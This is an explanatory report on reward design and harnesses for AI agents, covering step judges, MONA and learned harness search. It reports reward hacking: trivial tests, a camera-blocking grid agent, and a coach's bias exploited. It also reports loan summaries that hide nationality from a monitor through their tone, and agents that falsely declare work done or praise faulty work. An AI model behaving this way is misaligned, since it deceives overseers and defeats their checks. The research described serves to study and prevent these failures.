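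The solver wrote many solutions to each problem, and the judge, trained on step labels, picked one. With up to 1,860 solutions to choose from, the system solved 78.2% of the test problems. On newer exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 100 solutions each, the judge's choices were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a judge trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two judges had learned from different sets of solutions, so the researchers repeated the comparison on a smaller scale with identical data. The judge trained on step labels again did better, whatever the amount of data.

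However, Lightman and colleagues deliberately left the solver unchanged and trained only judges, which they used to choose among finished solutions. Their results show that step labels make a better judge of mathematics. A solver might still not learn more from such a judge, because it can adapt to the judge's mistakes during training.

### Why DeepSeek did without step judges

DeepSeek tried learned step judges while developing its reasoning models and gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that it is hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and people can't label enough steps for a large training run. Developers also have to spend more computation retraining the judge once the model learns to exploit it. DeepSeek adds that its failure doesn't prove the approach can't work.

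The company also had a reason close to Sutton's. It suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored and keep it from finding better patterns that people don't use.

DeepSeek did use one process reward. To stop R1 from mixing languages as R1-Zero had done, the company added a reward for the proportion of words in the right language, which a program could calculate without a judge. The reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

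*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends this idea. It argues that learned step judges bring back the opacity and vulnerability to exploitation that automatic answer checks had removed, and it proposes checking each step with ordinary code instead. If a step should return a list of temperatures, for instance, the code can confirm that it returned a list of numbers. These checks need no human labels, but they can't determine whether the agent was right to ask for those temperatures, which is the sort of judgement the battery agent lacks.

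### Judging what agents do

Step rewards are harder to design for agents than for math, because a line of algebra is right or wrong when the model writes it, while the value of opening another paper depends on what the paper contains. They may also be more useful for agents, because a rollout can last for hours and outcome training gives every action in it the same credit.

In *Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers*, Li, Hu and Wang (2025) of Tencent trained agents that search the web and run code. Most questions their company deals with have no answer key, so they had a language model read the agent's sequence of tool calls and judge whether the agent had gathered what the question required. The agent lost points for repeated or faulty calls. A separate model, which they did not train, then wrote the answer.

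The researchers compared these agents with others that learned searching and writing together and were rewarded based on a language model's grade of the final answer. On 855 factual questions with known answers, rewarding complete searches raised accuracy from 45.2% to 51.6% for a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 40.0% to 45.6% for one with 1.7 billion. The reported gains in planning were larger, at 8% to 12%, but the researchers measured planning by the same completeness they had rewarded in training, so the accuracy figures are more convincing.

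The likely reason is that the completeness judge made fewer mistakes. On 925 rollouts that people had labelled, the language model was right about completeness 74.6% of the time and about answers 65.3%. It is easier to notice that an agent never looked for recalls than that its summary of the recalls is wrong. The comparison is little evidence about tasks with a reliable verifier, because the rival agents didn't have one. But it suggests that developers of a battery agent could train the search before they know how to grade the report.

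Step scores can also help identify which of several agents caused a failure. *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards* (Li, Ren and Yan, 2026) trained teams of three agents using a "coach", a stronger language model that scores every action from 0 to 10. The coach receives the agent's role, the information it had and the output of its tools. If the last agent can't find a file that the first agent should have saved, the first agent gets the low score. On 30 competition problems, a team built from a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 49.2% to 66.7%. However, the paper compared the trained team only with the untrained one, so training on outcomes alone might have produced some or all of the gain.

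Their other experiment, on data-science tasks, shows how a step judge can mislead. Halfway through training, the team succeeded on 87.5% of attempts at predicting a number and 56.2% of attempts at predicting a category. By the end, success at predicting numbers was unchanged, but success at predicting categories had fallen back to its starting level of 43.8%. Throughout training, the coach scored work on number-predicting tasks 0.5 to 1.8 points higher out of 10. The researchers think the agents may have learned to exploit this preference, though with only six test tasks, this explanation is a plausible guess. The coach judged each action separately, so it could not detect the imbalance its scores were creating.

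### When step rewards make an agent short-sighted

Even an accurate step reward can teach the wrong behaviour if it measures only immediate progress. *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, October 2026) showed this with a game small enough for the researchers to calculate the best move in every position.

The agent has to identify which of four hidden possibilities is true. It can consult six unreliable tools or answer at any time, but each use of a tool reduces the reward for a correct answer. The four possibilities form two pairs. One tool gives evidence about which pair contains the true one, and two specialist tools each help to choose within one of the pairs. A player who looks only one step ahead can undervalue the first tool, because knowing the pair still leaves two possible answers. That tool is useful mainly because it shows which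 specialist to consult next. In a sample of 256 games, perfect play earned 0.770 on average, and the best one-step-ahead rule earned 0.716.

The researchers trained small models on different rewards and tested them in 1,024 positions where the best move differed from the short-sighted one.

| Reward during training | Chose the best long-run move | Chose the short-sighted move |
|---|---|---|
| Final result only | 88.7% | 8.1% |
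| Immediate progress at each step | 11.4% | 86.5% |
| Final result plus shaping | 87.9% | 8.8% |

The step-rewarded model interpreted evidence about as well as the outcome-trained model, with almost equally accurate internal estimates of the four probabilities, but it used those estimates differently. When the researchers increased the number of remaining tool calls from two to four, the outcome-trained model changed its choices nearly as much as a perfect player would, while the step-rewarded model hardly changed its choices.

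Wu and colleagues fixed this by letting later progress count towards the reward for earlier actions. When each further step counted half as much as the one before, the models still played mostly for immediate progress. When it counted 70% as much, they mostly chose the best long-run move. The researchers also found the same contrast between outcome and one-step rewards in a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that received the game as text. They wrote the step rewards by hand for a very simple world, so the experiment doesn't show how often real step judges have this flaw. But a real judge could have it. If developers reward the battery agent for each new fact it records, reading a long test standard will look like wasted time, even though the standard determines which facts are comparable.

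### Extra feedback that leaves the best policy unchanged

The last row of the table used potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. It gives an agent feedback at every step without changing its best policy, the rule for choosing actions that earns the most reward in the long run. The designer picks a function Φ, called the potential, that says how promising the work looks at any point. The reward for step t then becomes

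r̃ₜ = rₜ + βΦ(hₜ) − Φ(hₜ₋₁)

where rₜ is the original reward, hₜ is the history after step t, and β is the discount, the factor by which a reward loses value for each step it lies in the future. The potential must be zero when the task is over.

Suppose there is no discounting (β = 1) and the battery agent gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The designer sets the potential at 0 at the start, 0.3 once the agent has opened the relevant test standard, and 0.6 once it has also found two independent tests.

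| Outcome | Opens the standard | Finds two tests | Submits the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +0.3 | +0.3 | 1 − 0.6 = +0.4 | 1 |
| Wrong answer | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 | 0 |

The totals are the same as with the outcome reward alone. An agent that finds the right answer without opening the standard also gets a total of 1. But with a plain bonus of 0.3 for each standard opened, an agent could earn a high total by opening many standards and never answering.

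The general proof works the same way. Each step adds the potential of the point the agent reaches, and the next step subtracts it. With discounting, the factor β makes the two amounts match. Everything cancels except the potential at the starting point, so from any history h, the agent's expected future reward is the original minus Φ(h). Φ(h) doesn't depend on the agent's next action, so the ranking of actions and the best policy stay the same.

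A good potential can speed up learning, because the agent doesn't have to wait until the end for a signal. But the guarantee covers only the best policy, and a real training run may stop well short of it. Shaping also can't impose a human method, because it leaves the best policy unchanged. If citing weak sources is the best policy because it fools the grader of the battery report, doing so is still the best policy after shaping. Developers who want step rewards for safety need a reward that changes which policy is best.

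### The case for methods people can read

Outcome training reinforces whatever scores well, including strategies that nobody understands and tricks that exploit flaws in the scoring. In AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, its 37th move looked like a blunder to top players, who recognised it as brilliant only after the game. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that people could trust the move because winning at Go is perfectly defined. When the reward is flawed, people can't always tell whether a strange strategy with a high score is brilliant or is exploiting the flaw. Developers usually correct the reward when they find such tricks, but this doesn't help with the ones they miss.

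The research organisation Ought (2022) argued that developers should supervise the process instead of the outcome. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to unfold correctly in space because they understood the plan and every module, although they had never watched similar telescopes succeed. Ought wanted people to be able to trust AI systems in the same way. Developers would break a long task into short ones that make sense on their own, then train and check each part by how well it does its own job. Such a system could help with questions whose answers arrive too late to train on, such as a vaccine's effects decades from now, and it would have no overall score to cheat.

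Ought's example is a literature review on whether iron supplements would help a particular person. The system clarifies the question and searches for papers. It then checks whether each study's participants resemble the person, whether the study was a randomised trial and whether its risk of bias is acceptable. It discards studies that fail and summarises the rest, or relaxes the question if none are left. This closely resembles the fixed workflow for a battery report, and Ought admits that it is "far from a great process". One objection is that human supervision is scarce, and people might achieve more by defining the desired result carefully than by specifying and improving every stage.

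A related argument is about where agency, the pursuit of a goal over many steps, comes from. A language model can imitate goal-seeking people in its training text. Training can also select for agency by rewarding success, or the harness can supply it by giving the model a goal, prompting it for a plan and turning the plan into further prompts. If agency comes from the harness, people can read the plans and criticisms that pass between parts of the system as ordinary text, and they can read and change the written goal. If it comes from training, the goal is somewhere in the weights and may not be what the developers intended.

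On this argument, developers should train models to give honest, helpful answers to limited questions, and avoid any intensive training for success at whole tasks in the world. By the same reasoning, they should not search automatically for the harness that scores best on a fixed set of tasks, since that could also select for hidden agency.

The bitter lesson is a threat to this argument, because training the entire system end to end, harness included, might produce something more effective whose parts nobody can interpret. Messages between the parts might also drift from English into a more efficient code. But readable systems can use additional computation too. Language models could propose thousands of readable harnesses for a program to test, and this might be quicker than searching through all possible designs, because human language already contains good ideas about how to organise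 work. People could also insist on readability and accept some loss of efficiency. If a system became too complex for people to follow, a slightly weaker AI system could audit it, and a still weaker one could audit the auditor.

These replies show that readable agents could remain competitive. So far, however, developers have mostly trained agents on the outcomes of long tasks, and harnesses such as Freehand leave planning to the model. Even on this argument, a readable harness is less reassuring in that case, because a model with goals of its own may misrepresent its thoughts in the text that people read.

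### MONA: rewarding plans that people approve of

Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, looked for a way to keep reinforcement learning while removing its incentive for long, hidden schemes. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for everything that follows from it. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", gives an action credit only for its own step. In each situation s, the agent learns to choose the action a that maximises

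rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer may take as long as necessary and use elaborate methods, but must not look at how the action actually turned out.

Suppose the battery agent proposes to ignore every study published before 2022. Under MONA, an overseer scores the proposal immediately, and the finished report's grade never affects that score. The same one-step credit made Wu and colleagues' agents short-sighted, but here the overseer considers the later consequences when scoring each step. The agent gains nothing by preparing a trick in one step that would raise its reward in a later one.

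In one experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem, another model checked that they were correct, and Gemini then wrote a program that had to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same expected output. It earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. MONA used the same rewards and produced a model that scored lower on the training measure but higher on the good tests.

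In another test, the model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each applicant from the rewritten version alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality, and its score fell sharply when the researchers swapped the nationalities. The MONA model did about as well as possible without that information, and swapping the nationalities made no difference.

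The third test was a simple grid game in which an agent pushes a box into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects the box going in. An agent that took enough future steps into account learned to block the camera with one box so it could score twice, but the MONA agent did not.

The separation from real outcomes was essential. When the researchers based the approval on what happened after a fixed copy of the model finished the loan task, the hidden signalling returned. This is a problem for anyone who wants to label steps with little effort by checking which ones tend to lead to success, as several methods for training step judges do.

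The evidence comes from two-step tasks and a toy world, and the researchers designed all three tests to make cheating possible. They told the programming model that it was a bad programmer so that it had room to improve. MONA also can't prevent a trick that fits into a single step. In the programming test, the model could still write a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers. Farquhar and colleagues think such tricks are easier to catch, as long as developers keep each step small enough for an overseer to evaluate accurately.

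### Does a readable process reveal the real reasons?

The loan experiment also weakens the case for relying on readable workflows. The monitor saw everything the model wrote but found almost nothing to penalise, because the summaries signalled nationality through their tone. One applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. In two otherwise identical applications, the model's summary said she had a very low debt-to-income ratio when she was described as Welsh, but very little disposable income and a need for careful consideration when she was described as English. The model then used this difference to decide. Someone reading the workflow would have seen that one stage removed nationality and that the decision used only the resulting summary, and could reasonably have concluded that the process was fair.

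Uesato and colleagues had warned of this in 2022, noting that a model's written reasoning need not represent its internal reasoning, most of which takes place in the network's activations. A harness reliably records which tools ran and what text passed between the stages, but not why the model wrote that text. The superficial testing in Luu's experiments was a milder version of the problem.

Approval has a similar weakness, because training favours plans that seem sensible to the overseer, whether or not they are. MONA removes the incentive to prepare a trick for later but leaves an incentive to make each proposal persuasive. A language model acting as overseer may also have biases, like the coach that preferred number-predicting tasks. Adding a monitor to the reward doesn't solve this either, because ordinary reinforcement learning can teach a model to hide bad behaviour instead of avoiding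 it. That is a reason to keep some monitors out of training and use them only for checking.

### Would developers accept a less capable method?

MONA agents will almost by definition earn less measured reward than agents trained the ordinary way, which may discourage developers from using the method even if it makes agents safer. They would also be unlikely to discover anything like AlphaGo's 37th move, since no human overseer would have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems. They advise developers to improve monitoring first, and present MONA as preparation for systems whose plans people can no longer evaluate.

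Ought expected the pressure to come from ordinary engineering, because a developer who has built a system from readable parts can nearly always raise its overall score by training the parts together. The parts then stop doing the separate jobs they were designed for, and people can no longer interpret them individually. Ought conceded that this had already happened in computer vision and language processing.

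Developers will give up some performance for readability. DeepSeek accepted slightly worse performance so that people could follow R1's reasoning, which made the product more pleasant to use. But a developer of coding agents with good automatic tests would have to give up measurable performance for a safety benefit that customers can't see, and its competitors might not do the same.

The drawback of judging steps is smaller for work such as the battery report, where the available outcome score is poor. An expert may need a day to grade a finished report but only ten minutes to read a search plan and notice that it leaves out recalls. Rewarding good plans could produce better reports as well as more predictable agents, as long as the expert's idea of a good plan is sound.

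## Can a harness be learned instead of written by hand?

People can read a harness they wrote by hand, but it contains only what they thought of. In 2026, several groups had programs write the harness instead, keeping whatever raised the score. The resulting harnesses usually match good human designs and sometimes beat them, though they are often tested on the same tasks the program used in its search. Other researchers use a harness to train a model to follow a procedure, then remove the harness once the model has learned it.

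### How a program searches for a harness

Suppose developers want a better harness for the battery agent. They run the agent on 50 questions and save the trace of every rollout, which contains each prompt, tool call, tool output and score. A second model, the proposer, reads the traces and rewrites part of the harness. If the agent keeps reopening the same test standard after compaction, the proposer might add code that lists every document the agent has already read. A program reruns the agent on the same questions and keeps the new harness if the score improves. After a few dozen rounds, the developers test the best harness on questions not used in the search.

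*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) describes a search of this kind with very few rules. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, proposes each new harness. It gets a folder with the code, scores and traces of every earlier harness, and chooses what to read, which version to build on and how much to change. In the most demanding search, it typically read 82 files before each proposal. A typical search tries about 60 harnesses and takes a few hours. Lee and colleagues think the method became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents became good enough.

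The raw traces mattered most. On a text-classification task, a proposer that had only the code and scores of earlier harnesses produced candidates with a median accuracy of 34.6%. Adding summaries written by a model raised this only to 34.9%, while adding the full traces raised it to 50.0%. The search also matched the best accuracy of two search programs with more structure, using a tenth as many evaluations, and finished more than 10 points ahead of them.

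Such a search never changes the agent's weights, though Lee, Nair and colleagues call it a post-training procedure in another version of the paper. It resembles outcome training because both try variations and keep what scores well, but the search stores what it finds as code.

### What Meta-Harness found

In the classification experiment, gpt-oss-120b predicted criminal charges, diseases and chemical ingredients from descriptions, using labelled examples it had seen earlier. The learned harness averaged 48.6% on test data, against 40.9% for ACE, the best hand-designed harness, and used less than a quarter as much context. Most of the gain came from predicting criminal charges, and on the chemistry data the learned harness was 2 points worse. On nine datasets that the search had not used, the learned harness averaged 73.1%, against 70.2% for ACE.

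In mathematics, the search produced a program that looks up similar solved problems before attempting a new one. The program sorts each problem into combinatorics, geometry, number theory or other, and retrieves examples by a different rule for each. The search selected these categories and rules, though an engineer might have written a similar workflow. On 200 new olympiad-level problems, the program raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models, compared with no lookup. Ordinary keyword search scored within 1.3 points of the program. Lee and colleagues describe all five models as held out, but they had used one of them to choose the winning program.

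Lee and colleagues ran their third test on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and started the search from two strong human designs. With Opus 4.6, the learned harness passed 76.4% of the tasks. Terminus-KIRA, the better of the two starting designs, passed 74.7%, so the gain was only one or two tasks. Another hand-built harness, ForgeCode, is listed at 81.8%, although Lee and colleagues could not reproduce that score from its public code. With the weaker Haiku 4.5, the learned harness passed 37.6% of the tasks, compared with 35.5% for the best human design.

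Overfitting could explain these small margins, because Lee and colleagues searched for harnesses and scored them on the same 89 tasks. They considered the benchmark too small to split. They checked the code for text copied from particular tasks, but a harness can overfit without containing such text.

In the log of this search, the proposer's first six attempts all lowered the score. The first two combined repairs to the control code with a new instruction to clean up files, and the score fell from 64.4% to 58.9% and 57.8%. The proposer identified the instruction as the common factor, since it led agents to delete files they still needed. With the repairs alone, the score was 63.3%. The seventh attempt, which was the best in the run, left the existing procedure alone and added about 80 lines of code that list the computer's files, programming languages and memory in the first prompt. Like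 Freehand's usage meter, this code gives the model information without telling it how to work.

### Cheating and forgetting

*HarnessX* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the search more structure. One model, Opus 4.6, condenses about 10 million tokens of traces into short reports, decides which kinds of change to try, writes the changes, and criticises them. Each change comes with a prediction of which tasks it will improve. Ordinary code then makes the final decision on each version, and rejects any that fails a task an earlier version solved.

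Across 15 combinations of model and benchmark, the highest score in each run averaged 14.5 points above the starting harness. The largest gain was on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, where the small model Qwen3.5-9B rose from 53.0% to 97.0%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 83.6% to 94.8%. But these gains are based on peak scores on the tasks used in the search, with no test on new ones, so they probably overstate how much the harnesses would help elsewhere.

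The search also exploited the scoring. On the GAIA benchmark, one change raised Sonnet's score from 74.8% to 79.6%. Most of the newly solved tasks were real successes, because the change had repaired a search tool. In a few, the agent had found no information and passed only because its answer matched the format the scoring program expected. The system found this in the traces one round later and restricted the tool.

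Later changes also gradually undid earlier gains. With GPT-5.4 on GAIA, the score peaked at 73.8% in the fourth round and had fallen to 49.5% by the fifteenth, although the program was supposed to reject any change that broke a solved task. The check missed small losses because each task got two attempts and counted as solved if either succeeded. If the chance of success per attempt falls from 90% to 60%, the chance that the task counts as solved falls only from 99% to 84%. Many such losses can build up before the check rejects a change.

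Something similar happened on a customer-service benchmark, where the search kept adding reminders to the instructions. The first few raised compliance with the rules from 89.5% to 100%, but later reminders conflicted with the earlier ones, and compliance fell to 80.7% after the sixth. The critic had noted that the previous five changes were all of the same kind, but still approved the sixth. Engineers who add a new instruction after every failure can run into the same problem.

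To remedy this on GAIA, the researchers kept several harnesses and sent each task to the one that had done best on similar tasks. This version's final accuracy, 87.4%, was also its highest. The researchers then replaced the four roles with a single agent, which reached 86.4%. The difference is within sampling error, though the single agent used about 14% more tokens. A hand-designed division of labour therefore did little for accuracy in the search, just as it did little for strong models on machine-learning tasks.

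### What evolution adds to a bare harness

Lee and colleagues started their search from human designs, which makes it hard to tell how much it could have found without those designs. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Recipe, Many Harnesses*, started with only a short prompt, one shell tool and an empty memory. They ran the same search for eight programming languages and three models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each model acted as its own proposer. For each language, it had three rounds to learn from 20 software repairs, and the researchers then tested it on 50 others.

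The learned harness matched or beat mini-SWE-agent, the compact human-designed harness, in 14 of the 24 combinations. No model gained from it in Python. Haiku did better with it in every other language, while GPT-5 mini gained little in any language.

Most of what the search added was ordinary good programming practice. The most common rules told the agent to check that the code compiles, to run the failing test before submitting, and never to edit the test files. Which rule mattered depended on the programming language. In C++, code that didn't compile made up 70% of the mistakes the researchers could detect automatically, compared with under 10% in Go. The rule about test files is partly an adaptation to the benchmark, because the grader adds hidden tests to the same files, and an agent that has edited them gets no credit even for a correct repair. In normal work, programmers should often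 update the tests.

In the cases they could analyse, Yang and colleagues found that the model could have made every repair without the harness's rules. Agents in Python rarely made these mistakes, which would explain why the harness didn't help there. GPT-5 mini also made few of them, but it was the weakest of the three models in mini-SWE-agent. Its remaining failures came from not finding the fault or not knowing how to fix it, and a rule can't help much with either. How much a model gains from a harness therefore depends on the kind of mistakes it makes as well as how capable it is.

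Harnesses evolved for different languages shared more of their general rules than of their details. Yang and colleagues measured this overlap by dividing the number of items two harnesses shared by the number that appeared in either. For Haiku, the overlap averaged 0.55 for general rules and 0.12 for specific commands and file conventions. They then moved harnesses between five languages without changing them. The transferred harness helped in 18 of 20 cases, and on average gave 63% of the gain from a harness evolved for the new language.

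The worst case was a JavaScript harness used for TypeScript, which lowered the score by more than twice as much as TypeScript's own harness raised it. The JavaScript harness had the agent run the failing test. In C++ or Java, that also compiles the program, so the agent finds out if the code is invalid. TypeScript's test tools often don't check data types, but the benchmark's grader does, so the agent submitted code that passed its own tests and then failed the grader's. The battery agent could have a similar problem if it followed a rule from medical research to look for randomised trials, which hardly exist for battery fires.

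Learned harnesses can also transfer between models. The lookup program from *Meta-Harness* helped four models that were not used to select it. *Harness-Zero* used Qwen3.5-9B to evolve harnesses for spreadsheets, phone-style apps and a chemistry problem, then tested them unchanged with GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Average success rose from 68.6% with a minimal harness to 78.1% with the evolved ones. The exception was GPT-5.6 Sol on the apps, where its success rate was already 96.4% and fell to 94.6%.

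### Moving the procedure into the weights

Developers can also combine harness search with outcome training. HarnessX trained Qwen3.5-9B on rollouts that the search had already produced. Changing the harness alone gave peak success rates of 37.4% on GAIA and 49% on an online shopping task, and adding training raised them to 41.7% and 54%. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to improve its own harness. The model did about as well as *Meta-Harness* on that paper's classification task, without a stronger model to propose the changes.

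In these systems the agent still needs its harness after training. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoScaffold*, instead give a model written help during reinforcement learning and then take it away. The aim is to avoid groups of rollouts that all fail or all succeed, which teach the model nothing. If each rollout succeeds with probability p, a group of G rollouts contains both outcomes with probability

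u(p) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴳ − pᴳ

With eight rollouts and a 1% success rate, only about 8% of groups are useful. A hint that raises the success rate to 20% makes 83% of them useful. A hint that raises the success rate to 95% is too strong, because two thirds of the groups then contain only successes.

A teacher model, GPT-5.5, therefore adjusts the help every ten training steps. It reads the student's recent attempts and writes advice for each type of task. On household chores that involve two objects, for example, the student often put away only one, so the teacher wrote a strategy for finding and placing the second. Before the student gets new advice, the system tests it on tasks kept out of training. At most half of the groups receive the advice, so the student also practises without it. The teacher starts to withdraw the advice once the student succeeds without it more than half the time.

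After training with AutoScaffold, a 1.5-billion-parameter student completed 93.9% of ALFWorld tasks without any help, 7.2 points more than the same reinforcement-learning method achieved without a teacher. The gain was 4.0 points on questions that required a search and 1.4 points on one set of mathematics tests. On the mathematics tests, AutoScaffold did no better than SAGE, a method with hand-designed hint levels.

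The student did worse with badly managed help than with no teacher. It scored 8.1 points lower when it was given a fixed, ready-made collection of skills throughout training. It also did worse when the system skipped the tests of new advice, or gave the advice on every task. A written procedure can therefore interfere with learning as well as support it, depending on whether a person or program keeps checking that it still helps.

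*Harness-Zero* uses imitation instead. A program first evolves a specialised harness, and only a guiding agent sees its rules. The student, Qwen3.5-9B, works in a minimal harness. Before each of the student's actions takes effect, the guiding agent either approves it or replaces it with the smallest correction that satisfies the rules. The saved record contains only the final actions, as if the student had chosen them all, and the developers train the student to imitate these records. They then remove the specialised harness and the guiding agent. The table shows the student's success rates.

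| Version | Spreadsheets | Apps | Chemistry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, minimal harness | 31.0% | 26.8% | 12.0% | 23.3% |
| Untrained, Claude Code | 31.0% | 10.7% | 6.0% | 15.9% |
| Untrained, evolved harness | 39.0% | 48.2% | 38.0% | 41.7% |
| Trained on corrections, minimal harness | 44.0% | 58.9% | 30.0% | 44.3% |

On spreadsheets and apps, the trained student did better without the evolved harness than the untrained one did with it. On chemistry, the trained student recovered only part of the gain from the harness. Besides a routine for doing the work, the chemistry harness contained knowledge about reactions and code for checking molecules, which were harder for the student to learn.

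The student also learned more from corrections than from imitating a stronger model's work. On chemistry, it stayed at 12% after imitating complete rollouts by GPT-5.6 Sol. When GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the student instead, the student reached 15% if GPT-5.6 Sol could see the answer and 30% if it could see the evolved rules but not the answer. The student scored lowest, at 3%, after imitating GPT-5.6 Sol's rollouts in the evolved harness, because it kept calling tools that it no longer had.

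This approach needs a capable model as the reviewer. *Harness-Zero* reports that review by weaker models can do harm, and that an agent in this role then loses its advantage over a harness written as ordinary code. The table also shows that adding structure can hurt a weak model. Claude Code, a large general-purpose harness, lowered the small model's average by 7.4 points, while the harness evolved for each kind of task raised it by 18.4.

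### Training without the harness can make it a poor fit

A model and a harness may not work well together if developers add the harness after training. In *AgentSpec*, Chen and colleagues used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model on the simulated delivery job, with a reward for earnings. They then added different memory systems to the trained model. They also trained a second version that had to summarise its own history every eight actions. The table shows the average hourly profit for each setup, all using the same plain agent loop.

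| Memory at test time | Untrained | Trained without summaries | Trained with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.00 | 5.62 | 5.83 |
| DynamicCheatsheet | −2.89 | 5.02 | 8.27 |
| MemoryBank | 2.90 | 4.03 | 7.07 |
| OpenClaw | 3.36 | 4.79 | 6.57 |

MemoryBank and OpenClaw helped the untrained model but made the model trained without summaries less profitable. All three added systems helped the model trained with summaries. Chen and colleagues suggest that training without summaries had accustomed the model to one form of input, so the extra memory disrupted its decisions. However, a module in which several agents debate each decision raised the profit of a model trained without summaries from 5.80 to 7.87.

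g(C), the gain from an added procedure, was negative for MemoryBank, probably because the trained model lacked practice, as in the Polar experiments, and not because it had outgrown the memory. MemoryBank did help the model trained with summaries. The experiment used one small model and one simulated job, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. But a developer who plans to give the battery agent a particular form of notes has good reason to train it with those notes.

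### Is this for or against the bitter lesson?

Learned harnesses are evidence against the idea that all structure around a model will disappear. But they support Sutton's own claim, because search and learning do work that engineers used to do. Lee and colleagues cite his essay for the pattern that general-purpose agents overtake hand-made solutions once they can search the possibilities. They also apply the lesson to the search itself, leaving out most of the rules that earlier programs used to guide it.

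But the evidence doesn't yet show that search designs much better harnesses than people do. On TerminalBench-2, the program added 80 lines to a strong human harness and solved one or two more tasks. The search from a bare start matched or beat a human design in just over half the combinations. That human design was a small general-purpose harness, and an expert who spent a week designing one for C++ repairs might have done better.

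Human knowledge also enters through the proposer's training data. "Run the failing test before submitting" is standard advice to programmers and appears many times in the text language models are trained on. The advice probably came from there, and the search showed where it mattered by testing it against results. In AutoScaffold and *Harness-Zero*, the student also learns from a stronger model, so some of its gains may come from that model's training.

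People still choose the tasks and the scoring method, and these choices matter more when a program is searching for anything that raises the score. A blog post also titled *Meta-Harness* points out that this automation depends on having one clear metric. For the battery agent, testing 60 harnesses on 50 questions would produce 3,000 reports. No expert could grade them all carefully, so a model would have to grade them, and the search would tend to find harnesses whose reports that model overrates.

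Developers would at least have a chance of noticing a bad rule in a learned harness. The harnesses in *Meta-Harness* are 100 to 1,000 lines of code long, and Lee and colleagues point out that a rule written for one particular case is visible there. If the battery harness came to include an instruction to add citations the agent hadn't opened, an engineer could find the line and delete it. An engineer couldn't remove the same habit that way once training had put it in the model's weights.

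## Which parts of a hand-built harness last when models improve?

When a better model comes out, somebody has to decide which parts of a harness to keep, whether engineers or a search program wrote it. The decision depends on what each part is for. Most parts do one of five jobs, and a better model makes only some of those jobs unnecessary.

| Job | Example in the battery agent | Does a better model make it unnecessary? |
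|---|---|---|
| Make up for a weakness | A rule to write one section at a time | Usually, once the model no longer has the weakness |
| Supply local facts and preferences | A note that the client sells only to homeowners and wants two pages | No, unless the agent can find the facts itself |
| Check results | A program that looks for each quoted figure in its source | Only where the model has become reliable |
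| Enforce permissions | A block on sending the client's files to anyone | No |
| Keep long runs recoverable | A saved record from which a run can resume after a crash | No, and longer runs need it more |

Some parts do two of these jobs. A log of the battery agent's searches helps a model with poor memory avoid repeating them and lets the agent resume after a crash. A model with better memory would still need the log to recover from crashes.

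### Anthropic's harnesses for long-running coding

Anthropic has described two successive harnesses for building whole web applications, and several of their parts lasted for only one or two models. *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, from November 2025, covers projects too long for one context window, where each session started with no memory of the last. Claude often tried to build the entire application at once, ran out of context halfway through a feature, and had to guess in the next session what it had been doing. Later in a project, it sometimes saw how much already worked and declared the job finished.

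The engineers distilled their remedies from what good programmers do every day. In the first session, an agent wrote a startup script, a progress log and a list of more than 200 features, all marked as failing. It also saved the code in git, a system that records every version. In each later session, an agent made a small amount of progress, left the code working and updated the records. The agents also tested the application in a browser, according to ZenML's *Long-Running Agent Harness for Multi-Context Software Development* (2025).

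*Harness design for long-running application development* (March 2026) describes a harness in which an Anthropic engineer divided the work among three agents. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a specification, a generator wrote the program, and an evaluator clicked through the running application and reported faults. The table shows what happened to the main parts.

| Part | Problem it addressed | What happened to it |
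|---|---|---|
| Context resets with a handover file | Sonnet 4.5 hurried to finish when it thought its context window was nearly full | Dropped with Opus 4.5, which largely stopped doing this |
| Sprints, each covering one feature | The model lost coherence on large builds | Dropped with Opus 4.6 |
| Planner | The model started without a specification and built too little | Kept with Opus 4.6 |
| Evaluator | The model praised its own faulty work | Kept, but moved from every sprint to the end of the build |

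The engineer first compared the full harness with a single agent, both running Opus 4.5, by asking each to build a program for making retro video games. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, but the characters in its game appeared on screen and did not respond to the controls. The harness took six hours and cost $200, and its game was playable, although one level had a wall too high to jump over. The harness also attempted far more, because its planner had expanded the one-sentence request into 16 features over ten sprints.

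The engineer then cut the harness back drastically to simplify it. The result was worse, and it was hard to tell which of the missing parts had mattered, so the engineer started again and removed one part at a time. Opus 4.6 came out during this work. Without sprints, it built a music production program in 3 hours 50 minutes for $124.70, and it stayed coherent for one stretch of more than two hours.

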